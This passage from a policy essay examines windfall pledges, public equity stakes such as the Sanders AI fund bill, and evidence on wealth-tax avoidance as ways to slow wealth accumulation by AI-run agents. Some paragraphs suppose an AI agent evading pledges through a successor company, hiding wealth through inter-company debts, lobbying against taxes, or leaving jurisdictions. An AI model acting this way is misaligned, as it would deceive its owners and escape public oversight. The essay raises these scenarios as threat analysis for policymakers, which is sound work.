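| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% | 17.9% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% | 16.4% |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | 34% | 13.2% |

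*Own calculation from the example schedule.*

The company would need $600 billion of capital before it owed anything under the pledge. If everyone else's wealth grows by 14 percent a year, the pledge must take 30 percent of the company's profit to cancel its growth advantage. It would take that much only once the company earned about 16 percent of world output, when it would own roughly a fifth of the world's present capital stock (own calculation).

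O'Keefe and colleagues describe the schedule as an illustration, and a stricter schedule could start much lower. But they say that a signatory should not have to cut its reinvestment to unacceptably low levels. Someone who wanted to stop an Expansionist agent from outgrowing everyone else would have to drop that condition.

The pledge has an advantage over many profit taxes because it is based on the profit in a company's financial statements, which normally spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. An agent could not cancel its donation by buying more machines, as it could with a tax that lets it deduct their full cost immediately. It could still reduce its reported profit by spending more on research, including training its next model.

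### Why directors might be allowed to sign

Company directors cannot give away shareholders' money as they please. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. They use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a guide. Under the example schedule, a company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would already give more than that limit.

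O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned Zuckerberg over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

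In one worked example of a windfall pledge, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, when world output is $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting those payments at 10 percent a year and multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives the pledge an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million. In return, the company making the pledge might gain customers' goodwill, find it easier to hire researchers, and face less risk that a government would seize its profits.

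The argument weakens as large profits become more likely. If the chance were 20 percent and the profits were ten years away, the cost would be $340 billion by the same method (own calculation). O'Keefe and colleagues warn that companies will be less willing to sign once they see a clear prospect of a windfall.

An Expansionist agent would not find the pledge cheap even at a 1 percent chance, because it has no reason to discount distant money as steeply as shareholders do. At a discount rate of 1 percent instead of 10, the $650 million becomes about $320 billion (own calculation). So human directors would probably have to sign the pledge before the agent took over such decisions.

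### Investors, executives and escape routes

One objection is that investors would prefer companies that haven't signed a pledge, so the more public-spirited companies would struggle to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares. New investors could then receive a different class of shares, with a stronger claim on the windfall than the donated ones. They concede that the pledge may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives. The objection matters less for an agent that finances its growth from its own profits, because it doesn't need new investors.

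"The Windfall Clause" also argues that the pledge would probably not discourage innovation much. Profits that large are so unlikely that they account for little of a company's present value, and the company would keep at least half of every extra dollar of profit.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the pledge could give executives too much power. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company and the pledge takes half of its profits. The pledge reduces what the executive can spend freely from 10 percent of the profits to 5 percent, but the executive may also decide which causes receive the pledged half. An executive with strong political views might prefer this arrangement, and rivals with opposite views would have more reason to race.

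A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch independent trusts to distribute the money. The post's author answered that no company they knew of had created one, and that management would have a lot of say in the trust's design. The post recommends deciding in advance who receives the money, perhaps by giving everyone an equal cash payment. That would also keep an AI-run company from picking recipients useful to it.

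The same post notes that the pledge could conflict with high taxes. Suppose a company in the pledge's top bracket earns another $100 and gives away $50. Because of the 10 percent limit on deductions, it would still owe tax on about $90. At a 60 percent tax rate, it would pay $54 in tax, bringing the total of tax and donation to $104 (own calculation). Calculating the donation from profit after tax would solve this.

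Companies might also try to escape the pledge, and O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways:

- A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could cover the whole corporate group.
- It could pay the profits out as dividends first, but that would be illegal if it left the company unable to meet its obligations.
- It could sell its AI to a company that never signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

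The last answer assumes that the company is trying to make money for its shareholders. An Expansionist agent might accept a loss for the shareholders if that let the assets it controlled grow faster. For example, it could help set up a second company that had signed no pledge, train its successor there before either company was worth much, and let the new company take over the original company's customers. The original company would then never earn a windfall. Its shareholders could sue only if they noticed in time.

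O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company this rich might also defeat lawsuits or bribe officials. Among other safeguards, they suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

### Would competitors sign?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine whether companies racing to build powerful AI would benefit from a windfall pledge. They start from an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each company has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a company down, and the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

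How much safety the winner chooses depends on its lead in capability, Δ, and on "enmity", *e*. Enmity is 0 if a company likes a rival's victory as much as its own and 1 if it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the winner's best level of safety is

Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

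Suppose every company promises half the prize to causes it values 80 percent as much as keeping the money. Losing is then less bad for a company, because half the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. In the formula, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and safety rises to 0.72. The winner gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to avoid disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65. A pledge of 65 percent would eliminate the risk of disaster (own calculation from the formulas).

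Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from joining a windfall pledge, and usually more so when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway. This leader gains nothing from the pledge, and may be the company that others most want to restrain.

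The result assumes that the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, that the winner keeps its promise, and that winners and losers value the donations equally. The last assumption would not hold if the winning executive chose the causes. An Expansionist agent that cares only about its own growth would place no value on the donations. In the model, a partial pledge would then cost it money without changing its enmity, so it would have no reason to sign (own calculation from the model's formulas).

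### What companies have promised

A company offered to share a windfall with a government as early as 1946. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the governor refused the check to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

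OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted something close to a windfall clause in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

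Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-fold cap. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from a 26 percent shareholding. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the shares (own calculation, which ignores the right to more shares). The new arrangement is better for the public unless the company becomes enormously profitable, which is the case windfall clauses are meant for. Neither arrangement limits growth, because both apply only to money that leaves the company.

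Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has signed the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. These personal pledges could shrink the founders' fortunes without shrinking the companies, because when a founder donates shares to a charity, the company still has the same data centers and the same profits to reinvest.

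The more recent proposals would give shares to the government. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

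### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would require large AI companies to hand over half of their stock, a share ten times as large. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

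The shares have to be new. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the Treasury, reducing a 10 percent shareholder's stake to 5 percent. Whenever the company later issued shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough extra to bring the government's stake to 60 percent.

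Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could initially pay everyone in America over $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so went against the company's financial interests.

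The Sanders bill was still before the Senate Finance Committee, according to *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* (2026) on the bill tracker PolicySoup. It is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, and told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the White House had published no details by July, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional.

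The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, expects politics to replace commercial judgment in the boardroom. It also warns that competing companies might coordinate if the government chose directors for all of them. The bill forbids such coordination, but the ban would be hard to enforce when all those directors have the same goals. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says the government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. DeHaven also distinguishes the plan from Norway's and Alaska's funds, which came from natural resources those governments already owned or controlled.

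Under the bill, an Expansionist agent that used its own model to trade shares or run farms might owe nothing, because it might have no receipts from selling AI. AI companies that do owe the levy would also face the bill's separation rule. They would have 90 days to give up their other businesses and could no longer own or finance companies outside the AI industry. Like a medieval ban on church land purchases, this rule would keep an agent out of much of the economy, though its wealth could still compound within AI.

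The rule on new shares is less helpful, because it would favor companies that grow by keeping their profits, as an Expansionist agent does, over those that depend on outside investors. Suppose a company is worth $200 million, and the government and private owners each hold half. If the company raises $50 million by selling new shares, the government receives an equal number for free, and its stake grows by $25 million at the existing private owners' expense. If the company instead reinvests $50 million of its own profit, it issues no shares and triggers no further levy (own calculation).

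### What a one-off levy changes

A one-off levy lowers the level of the agent's wealth and leaves its growth rate alone. If the levy takes a fraction *f* of the agent's wealth relative to everyone else's, and the agent has a growth advantage of *D*, it returns to its old position after

−ln(1 − *f*) / *D*

years. For a levy of half, that is ln 2 divided by the growth advantage.

| Levy | Advantage of 3 points | Advantage of 6 points | Advantage of 50 points |
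|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 years | 10 months | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 23 years | 12 years | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 77 years | 38 years | 4.6 years |

*Own calculation, with continuous compounding.*

At today's returns, a one-time levy of half an agent's wealth could give people a decade or two to find a better policy. If AI-held wealth could double every year or two, the levy would hardly be worth the political effort unless the government repeated it often, and if it were repeated every year it would be a wealth tax.

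Even these figures assume that the levy takes assets from the agent. A levy paid in new shares leaves the company's assets intact, so it causes no delay.

### Dividends and votes

The shares could do more if the government used them to push for a dividend every year. The AI-run firm from earlier examples has $100 million of equipment and earns $20 million a year. If its shareholders made it pay out $6 million a year, or 30 percent of its income, its growth would fall from 20 to 14 percent, the same as everyone else's. A government with half of the shares would receive $3 million, and the private owners would receive the other $3 million. The dividend would slow the firm as much as a 30 percent capital income tax would, at least if the private owners did not give their half back to an AI to invest.

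The Sanders bill aims for a payout that could be large enough to do the work of a tax. It would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year without selling any shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Five percent of a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion. Because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total (own calculation).

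The effect on the example firm depends on how investors value it. If they value it at $100 million, the cost of its equipment, a 5 percent dividend is $5 million and the firm's growth falls to 15 percent. If they value it at $400 million, the dividend is $20 million, the firm's entire income, and its growth stops (own calculation).

But the bill does not oblige any company to pay a dividend, and exactly half of the votes may not be enough to force one. If the other shareholders voted together, the commission could block a merger but could not replace the board. Most large companies, though, have thousands of shareholders who seldom agree, so the commission would often win votes. It would also receive half of any special shares with extra votes, so a founder with 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent.

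The commission is less certain to use this power to slow accumulation, since none of its five goals mentions doing so. Voters might also prefer directors who let the companies grow, because the yearly payments would rise with the fund's market value.

Altman proposed a more gradual version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would transfer 2.5 percent of their market value in shares each year to an "American Equity Fund", and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. All adults would receive yearly payments in money and shares. If a company handed over 2.5 percent of its remaining privately held shares every year, the public would own half of it after about 27 years (own calculation). OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also suggests a public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in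 AI-driven growth.

The Congressional Research Service mentions a related idea, a "universal grant of basic capital". Basic capital gives people assets that produce an income, whereas a universal basic income gives them money to live on. In June, Amodei mentioned universal capital accounts as a possible response to job losses.

As with Piketty's capital endowments, the effect depends largely on whether people keep the assets. If they could sell, some would do so because they needed cash, and an Expansionist agent would be eager to buy. A ban on selling would prevent that, but individual owners would still be less likely than a single public fund to demand dividends from a company that never pays any.

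### A compulsory alternative

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher tax rate on profits for the most profitable multinational companies than for ordinary firms, whether or not they have signed a windfall pledge. In one example, a company with $100 billion of profit pays 30 percent or more and a family business pays 20 percent. Under the example windfall schedule, the large company would give away nothing, because $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of world output.

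The Windfall Trust would gradually raise the global minimum tax from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent for the largest companies. It estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. Countries where a company has its customers could also tax a larger part of its profit, which would spread the revenue more widely without changing the company's total tax bill.

A higher tax rate for the largest companies narrows the growth gap in a way that a flat tax cannot. Suppose all firms earn 20 percent before tax. Human-run firms pay a 20 percent tax and their owners reinvest 70 percent of the rest, so their wealth grows by 11.2 percent a year. The wealth of an AI agent that reinvests everything would grow by 16 percent at the same tax rate and by 14 percent at a 30 percent rate. Cancelling its advantage would require a 44 percent tax (own calculation) on its true profit, with no immediate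 write-offs for expansion.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose such taxes, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the pledge. They preferred to start with a voluntary pledge because they thought a global tax was politically infeasible, and because national governments would spend most of the revenue on their own citizens. They also warned that a tax would be much harder to pass once a company had earned a windfall and could spend it on lobbying.

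The Windfall Trust acknowledges that tax experts will doubt its plan, and presents it as a long-term strategy. It also expects companies to split into smaller legal entities to stay below the higher rates. An AI agent could do this especially easily.

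## What happened when governments taxed mobile wealth?

Windfall pledges and public stakes in AI companies are mostly untested, but several European governments taxed personal wealth every year for much of the twentieth century, and most have since stopped. The OECD (2018), an organization of mostly rich countries, counted 12 members with such a tax in 1990 and four in 2017. France then narrowed its tax to real estate, so only Norway, Spain and Switzerland remained by 2020, according to the Economics Observatory. Colombia, which joined the OECD that year, has since made its wealth tax permanent.

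### Why most countries gave up

Most of the taxes raised little money. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 OECD countries that taxed wealth in 1995. In ten of them, the tax brought in less than 0.6 percent of all tax revenue. Switzerland's raised much more, 3.9 percent in 2018, because its cantons tax the middle class too. In 2015, the tax started at between 25,000 and 200,000 francs of wealth, depending on the canton, and top rates ran from 0.13 to 1 percent.

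Elsewhere the rates were higher but the exemptions were generous. Sweden charged 1.5 percent on household wealth above a threshold, which for couples was 3 million kronor in 2006. It exempted pensions, art, jewelry and any private company in which the taxpayer owned more than a quarter. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues calculate in *Taxing Top Wealth* (2025) that the richest 2 percent of households therefore paid only about 0.5 percent of their wealth a year. The owner of an Expansionist agent that kept its wealth in one private company would have owed no Swedish wealth tax on it.

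Governments that repealed their wealth taxes usually cited economic harm and administrative costs, which looked high compared with the revenue the OECD reported. Valuation was also a problem. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax in 1997, after the constitutional court objected that outdated property values gave landowners an unfair advantage. In Sweden, supporters of repeal mainly argued that entrepreneurs were leaving, and named the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M.

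The Economics Observatory attributes the decline of wealth taxes to poor design, poor administration and a change in political ideas, and finds little evidence that the taxes hurt the economy. That is partly because they were so easy to avoid, and a tax that people can avoid also does little to slow the growth of a fortune.

### Three ways to owe less

People can lower their wealth tax bill by moving away, hiding or reclassifying assets, or saving less. All three reduce tax revenue, but only saving less slows accumulation, because a fortune keeps compounding after its owner moves away or hides it.

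A Swiss tax cut shows how much each response can matter. In 2009 the canton of Lucerne halved its wealth tax. Neighboring Bern cut its own by only about 14 percent, after a close decision against a larger reform. Brülhart and colleagues compared individual tax records from the two cantons and found that reported wealth in Lucerne grew much faster. They divide the extra growth as follows:

| Source of the increase in Lucerne | Share |
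|---|---|
| Financial assets of people who already lived there | 49% |
| Taxpayers moving in or staying instead of leaving | 24% |
| Higher house prices | 21% |
| More saving, including the money the lower tax left people | up to 6% |

The largest item is probably wealth that people already owned but declared only once doing so became cheaper. Swiss taxpayers report their own financial assets. Banks don't report them, and the tax office can inspect accounts only in criminal cases.

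The federal government withholds 35 percent of interest and dividends until the owner declares the asset, but this gives the rich only a weak incentive to declare. Someone who pays 34 percent income tax gets back only 1 percent of the income by declaring the asset, and then owes wealth tax of perhaps 0.5 percent on it. Declaring therefore loses them money unless the asset yields more than 50 percent a year. The withholding would give no incentive to declare shares in a company that never pays dividends.

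Across all 26 Swiss cantons, Brülhart and colleagues estimate that a cut of one percentage point in the wealth tax rate raises reported wealth by at least 43 percent within about six years. That figure is an extrapolation, because no canton cut its rate that much. The largest single cut, in Uri, was 0.4 points. Even the strongest responses were too weak for a tax cut to pay for itself.

### Who moves

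Rich people moving abroad was a fairly small problem in Scandinavia, although it gets most of the attention in political debate. Sweden's new government abolished the wealth tax in January 2007 with almost no warning. Jakobsen and colleagues compared the richest 2 percent of households, who had paid the tax, with households between the top 20 and top 10 percent, who had not. Within a year, the share of rich people leaving the country fell by 0.05 percentage points, or about 30 percent. The tax had therefore caused nearly a third of their departures, but few rich Swedes left in any given year. Estimates from two Danish reforms, a large cut that began in 1989 and full repeal in 1997, were very similar.

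These small flows add up, so a wealth tax that is one percentage point higher eventually reduces the number of wealthy residents by about 2 percent. When business owners leave, employment at their companies falls by a third on average, mostly because firms close. But other Swedish firms acquired 45 percent of the closed ones, and an extra point of tax reduced national employment by only 0.02 percent.

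Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that for every extra dollar a wealth tax should raise, the government loses 22 cents because people move and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. That leaves about 24 cents (own calculation).

People move more readily within a country than between countries. Spain suspended its wealth tax in 2008 and brought it back in 2011, and the region of Madrid immediately gave its residents a 100 percent credit against it. In *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*, Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2024) followed people who had been rich enough to file before the suspension. Six years after the tax returned, the credit had made Madrid's wealthy population about 7.5 percent larger and that of the other regions 1.7 percent smaller. A person with €3 million saved roughly €9,400 a year by moving to Madrid, or 0.3 percent of their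 wealth.

Regional tax offices confirmed that some of these people had fraudulently claimed to move, but proving it means tracking where a person spends the year. A new address in Madrid removed the tax on everything the person owned, including farmland outside Madrid. The other regions lost 5 percent of their wealth tax revenue this way, and about six times as much money in income tax. An AI agent that deducts everything it invests pays little income tax, so a region that drove it away would lose much less revenue, though the agent's wealth would keep growing elsewhere.

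*Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) summarizes research by Young and colleagues, who found that only 2.4 percent of American millionaires move to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population, even though some states have no income tax. They attribute this to "embeddedness", meaning that business contacts, family and friends keep people where they are.

Moretti and Wilson (2023), in *Taxing Billionaires*, found that 35 percent of the billionaires on the Forbes 400 list leave states that tax estates at death, even though the rate they actually pay is about half the official one. A billionaire can own houses in several states and run a company from any of them. An estate tax is also a single very large bill, which a person can avoid by living in a state without one at the end of life. Even so, Moretti and Wilson conclude that most states would gain more revenue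 from an estate tax than they would lose.

The most recent wave of departures was from Norway, which raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent in 2022. Dozens of very rich Norwegians, including the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, moved to Switzerland. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* argues that this pattern is hard to explain if each person weighed the costs and benefits of moving independently, and models a tipping point at which some departures set off others.

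The same paper describes what happened in Bø, a small Norwegian municipality that cut its part of the wealth tax from 0.85 to 0.35 percent in 2021. Iacono and Smedsvik found that people moving in accounted for about 79 percent of the resulting rise in taxable wealth, so the gain came mostly from other towns. Rich Norwegians could move to Bø without leaving the country or changing jobs, perhaps by buying another house.

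### What people hide

Colombia's experience shows how people evade a wealth tax when the authorities can check only part of what they declare. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2025), in *Behavioural Responses to Wealth Taxation*, studied tax records from 1993 to 2016, a period with four major wealth tax reforms, and matched them with the Panama Papers, leaked files from a law firm that set up offshore companies. People reported less wealth as soon as a tax applied, too quickly for a change in saving to explain the drop. They overstated their debts and understated business assets that no bank or other third party reported. The very richest also moved assets into entities in tax havens.

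Declared wealth stayed low for years after a temporary tax ended, perhaps because anyone who suddenly reported more would have drawn attention to their earlier returns.

Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2021), in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*, estimate that two fifths of the richest 0.01 percent of Colombians evaded tax, and that these evaders hid about a third of their wealth. If the evaders were as rich as the others in that group, the group hid about 13 percent of its wealth (own calculation). Much of this evidence comes from the many evaders who came forward under a government disclosure scheme. The Panama Papers leak also made detection seem more likely. Better enforcement can therefore recover hidden wealth, at least from people who fear getting caught.

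### What people stop saving

The best evidence on saving comes from Denmark, where banks, brokers and mortgage lenders reported most assets directly to the tax office. Until the late 1980s, the top wealth tax rate was 2.2 percent, one of the highest in the world. Starting in 1989, the government cut it to 1 percent and doubled the exemption for married couples.

*Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2019) used this reform to make two comparisons. The first was between couples whom the new exemption freed from the tax and single people with similar wealth, who still had to pay. After eight years, the couples' taxable wealth was 19 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The second was within the richest 1 percent. Denmark capped each person's total tax bill, so people at the cap already owed nothing extra if their wealth grew, and the rate cut didn't change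 their incentives. People below the cap did benefit from the cut, and their taxable wealth was 31 percent higher after eight years.

Only about a tenth of the first effect and a fifth of the second came from the tax taking less of people's wealth. The rest came from changes in behavior. In a model that matches these results, the effects grow to 30 and 65 percent after 30 years, largely because rich people care about how much they leave behind. Rich Danes typically keep accumulating wealth until about age 80.

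Some of the change in behavior may still have been people hiding wealth, since Danes had to report private company shares and foreign assets themselves. Few people reported wealth just under the exemption threshold, which suggests that evasion was modest, but the Danish study cannot rule it out.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Brülhart and colleagues collected estimates of how much reported wealth rises when a government cuts its wealth tax by one percentage point. The estimates range from almost zero to nearly 50%.

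| Place | Who paid the tax | Method | Rise in reported wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Top 4% | Bunching | 0.3% |
| Colombia | Top 1% | Bunching | 0.6–2% |
| Netherlands | Above €17,000 | Reform | 14% after 4 years |
| Denmark | Top 1% | Reform | 25% after 8 years |
| Catalonia | Top 1% | Reform | 32% after 4 years |
| Switzerland | Top 34% | Reform | 43% after 5 years |

Much of the gap comes from the method. Bunching studies count how many people report wealth just below the threshold where a higher rate begins. This detects people who declare slightly less to stay under the threshold, but not someone with ten times that amount who moves half of it abroad. Reform studies follow people for years after a tax change, so they pick up slower responses.

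The choice of estimate matters for models of AI and taxation. In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, a small wealth tax greatly reduces inequality. The simulation takes its avoidance figure from a bunching estimate, which implies that a 1 percent tax shrinks the taxable base by less than 1 percent (own calculation). If the response were as strong as the Swiss one, the simulated tax would collect much less and probably reduce inequality less.

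Bank reporting explains another part of the gap. Danish banks told the tax office what their customers owned and Swiss banks did not, so Swiss taxpayers could more easily leave assets off the form. They would still have found it hard to stop declaring a large sum all at once, because the Swiss tax office asks for documents when a change in wealth doesn't fit the rest of the declaration. Business owners can adjust more easily than people whose wealth is in a house or a bank account. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023), a study of a Norwegian municipal reform, notes that about half of the richest 0.1 percent own businesses and that evasion is more common at the very top, the group most studies examine.

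Exemptions affect the results too. A Swede with a taxable portfolio could legally move money into a tax-exempt private company without leaving Sweden. The Swedish tax office tried to stop this by treating a company's surplus cash as the owner's personal wealth, but this would not have affected a company that had already spent its cash on machines.

Rising house prices can increase reported wealth without anyone saving more or declaring hidden assets. When Lucerne cut its wealth tax, living there became more attractive and house prices rose, which accounts for a fifth of the measured rise in reported wealth.

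### Votes in France and California

In February 2025, France's National Assembly approved a yearly minimum tax of 2 percent on fortunes above €100 million, following Zucman's proposal. People whose other taxes came to less than 2 percent of their wealth would have paid the difference. Unlike Sweden's tax, it would have included business assets, which became the main point of dispute. Opponents worried about founders of startups such as Mistral AI, whose shares are worth a fortune on paper but pay no dividends. The Senate rejected the tax in June, and on October 31 the Assembly voted 228 to 172 against adding it to the budget.

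California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. A health care workers' union proposed it to replace federal health funding that the state was about to lose, and expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it on November 3, 2026, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*).

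Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, less than 0.4 percent of the tax the union expected them to pay (own calculation). The campaign would therefore have been worth funding even if it had only a small chance of changing the outcome. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups that usually side with Democrats also contributed to the defeat. They opposed the tax partly because California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, who might leave.

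Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, had begun cutting their ties with the state before the vote. Mark Zuckerberg instead promised to stay for eight years and made a deal with Meta that would have helped him pay the tax without reducing his ownership stake.

Voters narrowly approved a companion measure, Proposition 42, which bans California from taxing people's financial assets in future and may matter for longer than the defeat. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), state lawmakers cannot override the ban, and only another ballot measure can. The union plans to try again in 2028. Proposition 42 doesn't bind Congress, so a federal wealth tax remains possible.

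Taxes on high incomes did better in the same election. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. These taxes do little to slow the growth of an owner's wealth when the gains stay unrealized inside a company.

An AI-run company could fight a wealth tax in the same way. American companies can legally spend unlimited amounts on ballot measures, and an AI agent managing such a company could conclude, as the billionaires presumably did, that a campaign costs far less than the tax. Coordination might also be easier, since a few large agents would have more at stake than thousands of small donors.

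### An owner with no home or family

The legal owner owes a wealth tax, even if an AI agent runs the company. An owner in Stockholm would still have a home, friends and perhaps children at school, so the Scandinavian evidence on moving is a reasonable guide. Leaving would be easier, though, because a company that an AI manages does not need its owner nearby. Swedish firms lost a third of their jobs when the owner emigrated, which suggests that many owners had to choose between paying the tax and harming their business.

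There is much less evidence about wealth that belongs to a shell company or has no traceable owner. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) models an owner who leaves when the present value of all future wealth tax exceeds the cost of moving. Suppose two owners each have $100 million, earn 5 percent a year and face a 1 percent tax indefinitely. One is a person who spends 3 percent of their wealth each year, and the other is an Expansionist agent that spends nothing. Discounted at 5 percent, the person's future tax is worth $25 million today and the agent's is worth $100 million. Over the next 30 years alone, the figures are about $17 million and $26 million (own calculation). The agent therefore has more to gain from leaving, and it has no family to relocate.

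The agent's assets may still make it harder for the agent to leave. Data centers, mines and land cannot be moved abroad, and Sweden's law taxed former residents on assets they left in the country, although officials enforced this weakly. Trading accounts, software and cryptocurrency are far easier to move. About half of the wealthy people who left Sweden returned within ten years, but an agent would be less likely to return because it would have no family or friends there.

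Even if agents moved no more often than rich Swedes, their departures would do more damage over time because agents could stay rich for longer. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that one percentage point of tax reduces a country's wealthy population by 2 percent. That figure depends on how quickly new rich people replace those who leave, and it corresponds to people staying rich for about 15 years. If they stayed rich for 100 years, the same yearly flow would lead to a loss of about 11 percent (own calculation from their formula). Agents might also be more likely than people to leave together, since many could be copies of one model and whatever persuaded one to leave could persuade them all.

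The findings on hiding wealth apply best to AI agents, because they depend on who reports an asset and very little on who owns it. A bank can report an account whether a person or an AI gives the instructions. But outsiders can't easily report what a privately held model or dataset is worth, and these would be a large part of an AI agent's wealth. An agent with many companies could also easily overstate its debts, as some Colombians did, by having the companies lend to each other. Fear of punishment led many Colombian evaders to come forward, but it is unclear what would have the same effect on an agent.

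The Danish findings on saving mostly don't carry over to an Expansionist agent, which already saves everything and so couldn't respond to a lower tax by saving more. Only the mechanical effect would remain, and it keeps growing for an owner that never spends or dies. If Denmark had cut the tax on such an agent from 2.2 to 1 percent, the agent would have been about 10 percent richer after 8 years and 44 percent richer after 30. Both figures are below those for the richest Danes, but the agent's gain would pass 65 percent after about 41 years and continue to rise (own calculation). A tax that the agent couldn't escape would slow it less than it slows rich people at first, but more in the long run.

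Nearly all of this evidence comes from taxes below 4 percent, and the Swiss estimates come from taxes of at most about 1 percent. If an agent's wealth grows by 20 percent a year and everyone else's grows by 14 percent, the break-even tax rate is 5 percent. If each point of tax reduced reported wealth as much as in Switzerland, a 5 percent tax would reach about 12 percent of the wealth it was meant to cover. With the Danish response it would reach 29 percent, and if moving away were the only response, as in the Scandinavian migration estimates, it would reach about 90 percent (own calculation). No country has collected a 5 percent wealth tax for long enough to show which of these figures is closest.

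## What would it take to collect such a tax across borders?

A wealth tax that reached 99 percent of an agent's assets could still fail in the long run, because the untaxed part would grow faster. Suppose the remaining 1 percent sits in a country without the tax. It would become the larger part after about 46 years if it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, or after about 9 years if it grew 50 points faster.

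| Untaxed share at the start | Overtakes the rest if 10 points faster | If 50 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 4 years |
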